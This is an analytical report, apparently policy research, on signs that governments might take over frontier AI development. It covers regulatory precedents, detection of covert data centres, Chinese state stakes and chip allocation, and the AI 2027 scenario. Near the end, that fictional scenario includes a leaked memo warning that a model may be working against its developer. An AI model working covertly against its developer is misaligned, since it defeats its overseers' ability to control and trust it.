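### Medicines, aircraft and reactors

Experience in other industries is evidence against the argument that government review leads to control of development. The US government has certified aircraft since the 1920s and reviewed new medicines for safety since 1938, and private companies still design and sell both.

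Government review of medicines did spread into their development. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the government objected. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked and to get the government's explicit approval. Companies also had to submit their plans before testing a drug on people, and officials could stop the trial. The prediction that review will spread to earlier stages was therefore correct for medicines, but the prediction of state control was wrong, since companies still decide which diseases to work on and keep the profits.

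Nuclear power is the closest precedent for approval of training runs. An American utility needs a federal licence before it builds a reactor. For about 70 years, the government has controlled whether each reactor gets built, but it has not taken over the electricity companies.

Review can also give companies influence over the government. The Federal Aviation Administration has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work, and investigators criticised its dependence on Boeing after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. Government testers who use Anthropic's engineers and computing could come to depend on Anthropic in a similar way.

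AI differs from these industries because the NSA, which helps decide which models are dangerous enough to review, also has a use for models that are good at hacking. On June 5, three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA might ask for changes that make a model more useful for its own work. The Food and Drug Administration would have no reason to do this, because it has no use for the drugs it reviews.

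Both parties have also adopted some form of review, despite very different attitudes to regulation. Trump's administration began its own reviews after Mythos alarmed it, about 16 months after Trump revoked President Biden's reporting requirement. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Because administrations of both parties have responded to dangerous models with review, adopting it is weak evidence that a government wants to own or run a developer.

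### What would turn review into control of development

The table lists additions to the present reviews, from the least intrusive to the most.

| Addition | What officials could do | Would it reach development? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing before public release | Block a finished model | No |
| Approval before a developer uses a new model internally | Keep the model out of the developer's own research | Partly |
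| Approval of training runs above a set size | Prevent a model from being built | Yes, but only to forbid |
| Required changes to training data or methods | Shape what a model can do and how it behaves | Yes |
| Research goals set by officials | Choose what the developer builds | Yes, and officials would direct it |

Internal use is a borderline case because developers use their best models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. A rule that kept a company's researchers from using a new model could slow development even if the company could still train any model it liked.

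Requiring approval for training runs would clearly extend government control from release to development. A developer might have to submit its plans for any run above a certain amount of training compute, such as the 10^26 operations in Biden's reporting rule, and wait for permission to begin. Officials could then delay the most advanced research in the country or allow one company to proceed before another. Such a rule would need a much stronger legal basis than the June order, and developers would probably challenge it on free-speech grounds.

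Even if officials could refuse a training run, the government would not be running the project. The company would still propose the run, design it and own the result, as a utility does with a reactor. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that independent auditors can check. Under their approach, a state could restrict training without putting its own officials in charge of it.

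A government that approves training runs would start to direct AI development if it required companies to do particular work in return for approval. For example, officials might approve a run only if the company also trained a version for the NSA or assigned a fifth of its researchers to military projects. Anthropic has already agreed to set up teams for "shared government priorities" and to provide computing for government testing and research. It announced these as its own commitments and described them as security work, so they are only a weak sign of government direction. The sign would be much stronger if other developers had to make the same commitments to get a model approved and officials began to choose which models those teams built.

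## Would a government-run project be visible before it was announced?

The signs discussed so far mostly depend on someone publishing an order, a contract or a share deal. A government that wanted secrecy would publish none of these, but it would still need chips, electricity, buildings, researchers and money. A frontier project would need each in quantities large enough for outsiders to look for.

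### What a project would leave behind

Chips are easy to count at the source, because so few companies make them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory they use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller firms or to owners nobody had identified. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A very large secret purchase might also show up in a chip maker's accounts, because listed American companies must disclose when one customer provides a tenth or more of their revenue, though they need not name the customer.

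Building and powering a data centre creates records before the computers are switched on. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw roughly 100 megawatts, based on figures used by Koopmanschap and Barten. Grid operators report large new loads because they have to plan for them. Data centres also keep diesel generators for power cuts. The generators pollute, so owners normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often gives the address, the owner and a blueprint.

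Researchers' moves would be less visible. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that roughly tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development. If a few hundred of the best known changed employers or relocated, their colleagues would notice. Government spending appears in appropriations and procurement notices, and even closed institutions publish some of these. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, draws on thousands of AI procurement documents that the Chinese army published, some of which concern advanced American chips.

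### How well outsiders find data centres

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the most thorough public effort to find AI data centres. Epoch's researchers start with news reports, permits and company statements, and then search satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Cooling units outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

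The cooling units also show roughly how much computing is inside, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The researchers estimate the capacity of one unit from the number and width of its fans, multiply by the number of units, and adjust for heat from other equipment. For seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google site in Omaha, the method gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit implied. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power consumption to be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure 80 percent of the time.

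On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Coverage had been about 15 percent in November 2025, when 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* described the project. These figures measure how much one small team has documented so far, not how likely it is to detect a given site, and the team concentrates on very large sites that opened in 2024 or later.

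Koopmanschap and Barten take their detection rate from an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, which fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but need cooling equipment normally found on a much larger one. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt limit rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

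Large sites can mislead observers too. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI once calculated a power figure of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Company announcements can't replace satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared the two at a site in the United Arab Emirates and at xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found that the announcements did not always match what was on the ground.

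All this assumes that the government isn't trying to hide the project. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, studied concealment for its scenario *Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's chips. It estimated that China, with a year to prepare, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence (an 80 percent interval, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*). The middle estimate was about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, six times as much as the two Argonne supercomputers planned for the Genesis Mission. The group stresses how uncertain these estimates are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) expresses the estimate in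 reverse, saying that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips.

### Why a domestic project is a different problem

Most of this research asks whether one country could catch another cheating on a treaty. The nuclear precedent is encouraging. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), international inspectors and national intelligence agencies kept the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the period after the Cold War. But the agencies that watch foreign sites would be insiders in an American project, legally bound to keep it secret. A treaty partner can also bargain for inspections. In 1963 the United States wanted seven a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the Soviet Union offered three, numbers that War on the Rocks describes as political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The American public can't bargain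 with its own government in this way, and has to rely on Congress, courts, journalists and leaks.

Outsiders can learn considerably more about a project in the United States than in China, because American counties put permits online, investors demand accounts, and reporters can drive up to the fence. But the federal government can cut off some of this information. In 1995 President Clinton exempted the Air Force's secret base at Groom Lake, Nevada, from disclosing what hazardous waste it had produced, after former workers had sued over toxic fumes. A president could grant a similar exemption for the generators at a data centre on military land.

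The US government would not need to hide the data centre for an AGI project. A secret enrichment plant is incriminating once found, but the United States has thousands of data centres, and one more would probably not stand out. When the National Security Agency built a huge one in Utah between 2011 and 2014, it held a public groundbreaking and kept the work inside secret. Satellite studies could have a high probability of finding a new American cluster without showing whether the government directed the work in it.

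Foreign governments, particularly China's, might know a fair amount about a US project before the American public learned of it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built with existing components would risk having Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices deep inside its data centres.

### Classified budgets

The government publishes the total of its intelligence budget, about $106 billion in fiscal 2024, but not how it spends the money. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of an AI data centre at $30 billion per gigawatt, including the chips. A site as capable as the two Argonne machines would draw about 250 megawatts if it used H100s, and cost about $7.5 billion. Spread over three years, that is a little over 2 percent of the intelligence budget a year, which officials could plausibly hide. The 7.4-gigawatt cluster that Berg and Ho imagined for a national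 project would cost about $220 billion, twice the annual intelligence budget, and officials could not hide it there.

Smaller programmes do go unnoticed in government accounts. DSIAC's *AI arms race* describes a secret Pentagon effort to use AI to find mobile missile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. Spending on it was rising, but the few public details were so hard to find that the work had gone largely unreported. Agencies can also leave classified purchases out of their public procurement notices.

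### Rented space and programmes inside a company

A government could rent data centre space instead of building its own. Shah and Feldman (2026) point out that American and Chinese companies already lease space in the same commercial data centres, so knowing who owns a building does not reveal who uses it. Epoch AI has the same difficulty with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose rental agreements for particular sites are often secret. An agency that rented through a contractor would be even harder to identify.

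Shah and Feldman worry, though, that a tenant in a shared building can plant a spying device or tamper with its neighbour's hardware. A government that began an AGI project partly to prevent theft would not want to house it in one. It could take over a whole site and add guards and fences, but the previous customers would have to go elsewhere, and some would probably talk.

A classified programme inside a private developer avoids most of these problems. Officials would sign a secret contract with the company, obtain clearances for some of its researchers, and have them train a model on chips the company already used. Satellite images, chip sales and, if the company bore the cost, federal spending would show nothing new. A 100-day training run on the equivalent of 250,000 H100s would occupy less than 2 percent of the chips that Epoch AI traced to named companies, counting each as one H100.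 Any single developer has far fewer chips, so its other teams might notice that they had less computing power.

A government could direct some kinds of AI research that need hardly any chips. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. An official could decide which ideas a team working at that scale pursued, and nobody outside could detect this from the hardware. Scher adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a project that pushed the frontier would eventually need big clusters. A project inside a large developer would already have them.

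American companies have kept comparable secrets. Lockheed's F-117 stealth fighter first flew in 1981, and the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until 1988. From 2007 several of the largest internet companies gave the National Security Agency users' data under a programme called PRISM, which the public learned about in 2013 when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents. Securities law might not expose a programme at a publicly traded company either, because it lets an agency head, acting under the president's authority, excuse the company from ordinary record-keeping duties on national security matters.

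An AI developer would probably keep the secret less well than Lockheed did. Its researchers change jobs often, and those without clearances would notice colleagues moving to an office they couldn't enter. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among ways to find covert projects. But staff with clearances can go to prison for telling a newspaper, and if they legally report to an inspector general or a congressional committee instead, the public might still not find out.

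A project run through a single private contractor would be the hardest to detect, and it is also among the likelier kinds. *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* asked forecasters how a project led by the US government might produce a specified advanced AI system first. They gave 14 percent to a consortium of laboratories, 9 percent to a single private contractor, and 4 percent to a company that the government nationalized midway. They also gave 4 percent to direct construction by a government laboratory, which would probably leave the most physical evidence. A consortium would be hard to hide because competitors would have to cooperate.

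### What the Manhattan Project's size gave away

The atomic bomb programme shows that a government can keep a project's purpose secret even when its buildings are in plain view. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the Army built a city of about 75,000 people. At Hanford, Washington, it evicted some 1,500 residents and brought in tens of thousands of construction workers. Neighbours and employees knew that something enormous was going on, but most did not know what the plants made.

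The spending also attracted attention. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation of waste in war contracts, asked about the Hanford plant. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told him only that it was part of a very important secret project, and Truman dropped the inquiry. The following year Stimson and his colleagues briefed seven congressional leaders, who agreed to get the funding approved without telling other members what it was for.

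Government censors asked editors not to mention atomic energy, but in March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* still described a forbidden city in New Mexico under a scientist named Oppenheimer. Its columnist could only guess at the work done there. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had already inferred it in 1942, when he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Soviet spies later supplied the design. The Soviet government therefore knew what the factories were for years before Hiroshima, when nearly all Americans first found out.

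A modern government would find parts of the Manhattan Project's secrecy harder to reproduce, because it has no peacetime censorship office and anyone can buy satellite images. But a halt in published research, the clue Flyorov noticed, is no longer useful, because AI developers already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. The Army also had to explain factories unlike any that existed, while a government data centre could pass for an ordinary commercial one.

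### What silence can show

The five kinds of control would come to light at very different times.

| What the government controls | What outsiders would probably notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A bill, a payment to shareholders or a lawsuit | Before the transfer, or as it happened |
| Chips and electricity | Construction, or customers who lose capacity | A year or more before a new site opened, but late if the project used existing chips |
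| Release | A product that disappears or a launch that slips | Within hours for a model in use, perhaps never for one that nobody had announced |
| Use | A leak or a contract dispute | Usually after the use had begun |
| Research | Departures, whistleblowers | Late, and perhaps never |

Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the government is building a huge new cluster, and a 90 percent chance that the public would have noticed if it were. If no evidence appears, the first estimate should fall to about 0.5 percent. Suppose they also see a 5 percent chance of a classified programme inside a developer, but only a 20 percent chance that the public would have noticed it. The same lack of evidence then lowers the estimate only to about 4 percent. A lack of public evidence can therefore nearly rule out a national project on the scale of Berg and Ho's, but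 it is only weak evidence against officials having begun to choose what one company's researchers work on.

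## How would the signs differ in China and other states?

The signs described so far are informative partly because the American government rarely takes such steps. It had no seat on any frontier developer's board in December 2026, so taking one would be a change of policy. In China, the Communist Party has branches inside most large private companies, regulators can summon executives at short notice, and state funds invest throughout the technology industry. A small state shareholding in a Chinese developer would be likely whether or not a takeover was coming.

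Suppose, for illustration, that a state shareholding would precede 80 percent of takeovers in either country, but that it would also appear in 5 percent of cases without a takeover in the United States and 70 percent of such cases in China. Someone who put the chance of a takeover at 10 percent should raise it to 64 percent after seeing a shareholding in the United States, but only to about 11 percent after seeing one in China.

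The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach steering. Security reviews, data rules, state purchasing and informal guidance already let officials shape what companies do, so Beijing has less need to seize them. It also has reason to avoid doing so, because a laboratory that officials can compel to cooperate might still fall behind its competitors if it lost its best engineers and spent its time reporting to ministries.

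| Sign | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| A state fund buys 1 percent of a developer | A new policy towards AI companies | Common, and often about content or money |
| An official joins a board | A first for a frontier developer | Already the case at a ByteDance subsidiary |
| Developers must register chatbots before release | A large step beyond the present reviews | Routine since 2023 |
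| Officials decide which developer gets scarce chips | A strong sign | A strong sign, and partly happening already |
| Officials choose a developer's research goals | Close to a government-run project | Close to a government-run project |

### Special management shares

Chinese golden shares are officially called special management shares. The government has used them since 2015 to reform state-owned companies, according to Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*. In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, ordered online news services to adopt them too (Sayari's *China’s Use of Golden Shares*). China's media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1 percent of the company, a board seat and the right to review content (The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023)).

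A fund connected to the internet regulator bought 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and nominated one of the subsidiary's three directors. According to Asia Fund Managers' *China takes golden shares in Alibaba, Tencent next*, this director, Wu Shugang, has a say in strategy, acquisitions and the use of profits, as well as some control over content. In January 2023 a similar fund took 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary to tighten control over a video service and a web browser. The rights that came with many of the other stakes were unclear at the time.

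Wu's seat gives the Chinese state more formal power than a 5 percent stake in OpenAI would give Washington. Yet ByteDance has since built one of China's most popular chatbots under its own managers. Special management shares were designed for media companies, mainly so the regulator could control what people read and watch. A share in DeepSeek would be a slightly stronger sign of nationalization, because DeepSeek has no news or video business. But its chatbot answers political questions, so the regulator could still want the share to control content.

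### State money in the model developers

State investment is even more common than special management shares. According to China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026), state-linked investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital in China's private equity market in 2022, up from 79 percent a year earlier. A Chinese start-up that needs a lot of money can therefore hardly avoid state investors. Several city governments, for example, have invested in Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.AI.

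DeepSeek did avoid it until 2026, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the company from his hedge fund's profits. In June it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) from outside investors and Liang himself. Many had expected the state's main semiconductor fund to lead the round, but Liang put in 20 billion yuan of his own (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). Most of the other investors had to go through a partnership that Liang manages, which gives them no votes and bars them from selling for five years.

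The exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund that put in 1 billion yuan. EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* reports that the fund bought its shares directly, can sell them at any time and kept its votes. At the valuation Jiang gives, about 400 billion yuan, the fund owned roughly 0.25 percent of the company. That is far too little to outvote Liang, but the fund presumably has influence beyond its votes, because it was the only investor exempt from his terms.

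More state investors followed in the autumn. Registration records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* show that a new investment vehicle holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. The state-owned phone company China Mobile supplied about 7.7 percent of the vehicle's money, which gives it an indirect stake in DeepSeek of about 1.3 percent, worth about 8 billion yuan. China Telecom, also state-owned, joined the round, but so did Tencent, the battery maker CATL and several ordinary investment firms.

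Liang still appears to direct DeepSeek's research. He told investors in May that the company would do anything that made its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. Because he controls the votes, he doesn't have to obey other shareholders, but he may not be able to refuse an official. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's for training after persistent technical failures. In that case, officials influenced DeepSeek's choice of equipment, though apparently not its research goals, and they accepted its return to Nvidia.

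Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot and MiniMax also remain under private management. They sell competing models, and their executives discuss spending plans with investors much as American executives do. The evidence on military work is disputed. The Cairo Review finds no sign that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved with the military, but an American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping it.

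### State laboratories and computing

China also has AI laboratories that the state founded and largely funds. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory publish capable open models. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen helped Huawei train a large language model on 2,048 Huawei processors in 2021. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence aims to build AGI, although its founder, Zhu Songchun, doubts that scaling up language models will achieve it. A government-run AGI project could grow out of any of these laboratories, but in 2026 the best Chinese models came from companies.

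The state has more influence over computing. Since 2022, a programme has directed new data centres to eight regional hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap electricity, and some cities give start-ups vouchers to rent processors. According to The Cairo Review, the current five-year plan adds government purchases of computing and national "monitoring and dispatch", which could let officials move work between centres. The industry ministry wants the country to have 9,800 exaflops of AI computing by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years (Hart, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, 2026). An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. If the ministry counts at 16-bit precision, as Chinese statistics usually do, the target equals the computing power of about 10 million H100 chips.

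That is over a third of the 27 million in Epoch AI's hypothetical American project, but the Chinese target covers the whole country, including chips that Alibaba and Tencent buy for their own customers. The five-year investment is less than four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Such a network is more like a power grid than a laboratory. It would become part of an AGI project if officials used their dispatch powers to give one developer most of the capacity for months.

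### Who gets the chips

Officials already influence which Chinese companies can buy foreign chips. In July 2026, Beijing was reportedly ready to allow limited purchases of Nvidia's H200 to ease a shortage of training chips (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). It later signalled that it might let some domestic companies buy a newer Nvidia chip designed for professional computers (Liu, *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*). But by November it had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*).

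An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, though it has more memory. The blocked shipment was therefore equivalent to about 60 percent of the computing power that Chinese firms were expected to be renting abroad at the end of 2026. A government in a hurry to build AGI would have had a strong reason to let it in. Beijing may care more about protecting Huawei's market, or may think relying on American chips is the greater danger in the long run.

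Because computing power is scarce in China, the sign to watch there is how it is allocated. American rules that took effect on November 19 stop data centres outside the United States from giving Chinese clients significant computing power without a licence. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate that such centres supplied about 30 percent of Chinese firms' AI computing. China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, was running at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. An analyst whom Kok and colleagues interviewed expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to end up renting computing power from their rivals.

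If officials let price and existing orders determine who gets scarce chips, the shortage will concentrate Chinese AI in the largest companies without making it a state project. An instruction to SMIC and Huawei to supply one developer first would be much stronger evidence of centralisation than another state shareholding. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. Each is about half as fast as an H100 by Huawei's own figures, so the cluster would have about a third of the computing power planned for the two Argonne supercomputers. The cluster's size alone would not show official favour, because DeepSeek can now afford it.

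### Registering a model

Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, many of them on politics. Several hundred services have registered. The rule exempts models that a company uses only for research or offers only abroad, so it controls release but not training. Compulsory registration would be a major change in the United States, but new chatbot approvals are routine in China.

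China added a second kind of registration on October 16, 2026, when the commerce ministry began requiring companies to register certain transfers abroad and proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of some models on foreign servers but exempts foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app. Six days later, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas (*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)). The government had gained a way to control transfers abroad, but it quickly allowed these two leading developers to proceed.

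Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. These talks deserve more attention because officials who regularly discuss unreleased models with developers could start commenting on what those models should do, as American reviewers could.

### A centralised AGI effort or AI for the whole economy?

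Some observers think Beijing is moving towards a centralised AGI effort. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. State funds have since invested in the developer most openly committed to AGI, state laboratories are working towards the same goal, and the government is building computing capacity that it could redirect to an AGI project. Officials could start such a project without announcing it by telling several companies to contribute staff and chips, and the companies would find it hard to refuse.

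The other reading is that Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through the economy. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, which covers factories, hospitals and public services, aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027. Luong's paper for the U.S.-China Commission reached a similar conclusion based on the companies' cheap, open models. The Politburo's phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would describe an ordinary chatbot. Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, uses the term "managed pluralism", which fits a system where many developers compete under conditions the state has created.

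The second reading fits what the government had done by December 2026 much better. It had several developers competing for the same scarce chips, and it kept out a huge shipment of them that would have sped up training. But China could spread AI through the economy and still sprint later, and the laboratories and computing would help with both. The investments in DeepSeek are also weak evidence, since a state that expected large profits from AI would want shares too.

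The Cairo Review lists conditions under which Beijing might turn to harsher measures: a vital laboratory resisting guidance, a serious AI accident, a war over Taiwan, or an American breakthrough while China still depended on private firms with other priorities. Developers might also come to rely on foreign data centres in ways Beijing won't accept, though the American rules of November will reduce that reliance. Even under these conditions, it predicts tighter licensing, compulsory access and controlled allocation of computing before any formal seizure. An observer waiting for an expropriation order could therefore miss the change. Better signs would be someone from a ministry replacing Liang as head of research, or an order for DeepSeek and Alibaba to merge their model teams.

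### Britain, the European Union and the Gulf

European governments are in the opposite position to China's, with plenty of regulation and few frontier developers to take over. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner and probably most of its computers are American. If the British government seized DeepMind, it would get little more than the London office and its researchers, who could leave. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models by agreement with their developers, which gives officials knowledge of the models but very little control over them.

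Public computing in Europe serves research and industry, much as the Genesis Mission does. Britain's largest AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Each would be about as large as Argonne's Solstice. The plan relies on companies to provide much of the money and use much of the computing, so a finished gigafactory would be a sign of a government project only if the EU reserved it for its own model.

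Some Europeans want a shared AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva that twelve countries founded in 1954. Member states pay for CERN, each has a vote on its council, and it publishes its results and does no military work. An AI laboratory with the same structure would be a government-run AGI project if its members made AGI its goal. Money is the main obstacle. CERN's annual budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs, less than the four large American companies planned to spend on an average day in 2026. The European Commission has started only a much smaller pilot, RAISE, in November 2025 with about €107 million. It pools funding and computing for AI in science but has no central laboratory where researchers train one model.

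European states also own small stakes in developers. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in Mistral, the leading French developer, and Britain set aside up to £500 million for a unit that backs domestic AI companies. Neither government directs research through these investments. A large European stake could mean something different from a large American one, because its most likely purpose would be to stop a foreign company from buying the developer.

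In the Gulf, AI development starts under state ownership. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain, which the crown prince chairs. In Abu Dhabi, a government research institute trains the Falcon models, and the state-backed fund MGX, chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Falcon fits the definition of a government-run project more closely than anything in Washington does, except in scale and ambition.

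These governments depend on the United States for chips, and they have mostly spent their money on data centers for others to use and on shares in AI companies. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that a local company, G42, would build and American companies would operate. If Abu Dhabi took back that computing capacity for its own models, it would be a stronger sign than founding another state company. The US government would probably notice first because it licenses the chips.

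### Can one state's move prompt another's?

The claim that state control spreads between rivals rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Barnett and Scher expect a US national project to start an arms race, and they think war is more likely under such a project than under continued private development. The Cairo Review describes how state control could spread by mistake. Chinese analysts read the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic as proof that the US government will not let a company's values stand in the way of security, while American analysts often treat Chinese developers as already nationalized. Each government could then centralise AI development in response to a project the other had not started.

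The events of 2026 offer some evidence about milder measures. Chinese officials tracked the restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Shenzhen commerce promotion centre's weekly trade bulletin (2026) listed it on June 22, ten days after it began, and its withdrawal on July 6. The talks about limiting foreign access to Chinese models became public in July, and the draft export controls followed in October.

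This order of events is consistent with Beijing reacting to Washington, but it has other explanations. AsiaOne reports that Mythos worried Beijing because of what it could do in a cyberattack, so the same model may have alarmed both governments independently. The ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country (Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*). The draft also leaves foreigners free to use models online, whereas the American measure cut off their online access to two models.

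In an older and clearer case, China added recommendation algorithms to the same export catalogue in August 2020, three weeks after President Trump moved to force a sale of TikTok. This gave China a say over any deal. American chip controls have had a similar effect since 2022 by strengthening Beijing's case for making Chinese companies buy Chinese chips. Rivalry can also lead to restraint. In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

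There is less evidence about how states respond to a rival's full national project, because no state has openly begun one. The U.S.-China Commission's 2024 recommendation shows that fear of a rival can lead to a proposal, but so far it has led to nothing more. The atomic bomb is the best precedent. Stalin approved a small programme during the war, after his spies reported on British and American work. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he created a committee with sweeping powers to build a bomb quickly.

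## In what order would the signs appear, and how much weight does each deserve?

The most detailed published guess at the order of events is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, released in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. *AI 2027* proceeds month by month, draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, and centers on a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

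### From contracts to an oversight committee

China moves first in the scenario. In mid-2026 its leader makes the country's AI companies share information, and over the next year the best researchers join one group under DeepCent. More than 80 percent of the country's new chips go to a single site at a nuclear power station.

The American government begins by buying more from OpenBrain through Pentagon contracts in late 2026. In February 2027 officials see a model that is nearly as good as the best human hackers, and a staffer writes the president a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization. The president's advisers, who run technology companies, argue against nationalization, so he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract. Chinese spies then steal the model, and military and intelligence personnel join the company's security team.

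By May the contract requires a security clearance for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. In August the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to give OpenBrain its competitors' data centres. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, and the government sets up a committee of officials and executives to oversee OpenBrain. Officials think about replacing the chief executive but back off when employees protest.

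In one of the scenario's two endings, the president uses the DPA in November 2027 to shut down the AGI projects of five competitors and sell most of their computing to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20 to 50 percent. The AI Futures Project calls this "a form of soft nationalization". It works because the heads of the five companies don't sue, accept token payments, and join the merged project. Without their consent, the plan would probably fail in court, since the Act no longer lets a president take property.

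This merger comes from the second of AI 2027's two endings, which was written to find a path on which humans stay in control. The first ending, which has the same starting point, was considered the most plausible. In it, OpenBrain keeps racing and government involvement goes only as far as the joint committee.

### What the authors have revised

The authors have mostly revised their dates for the technology. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. By the end of that year Kokotajlo expected an "automated coder" in late 2029, meaning AI so useful that a developer would rather lay off its human software engineers than give it up. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved this to mid-2028, and the group's next update shortened the forecasts slightly. Its *Q3.5 Timelines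 Update* of November 2026 shortened them sharply. All its authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down.

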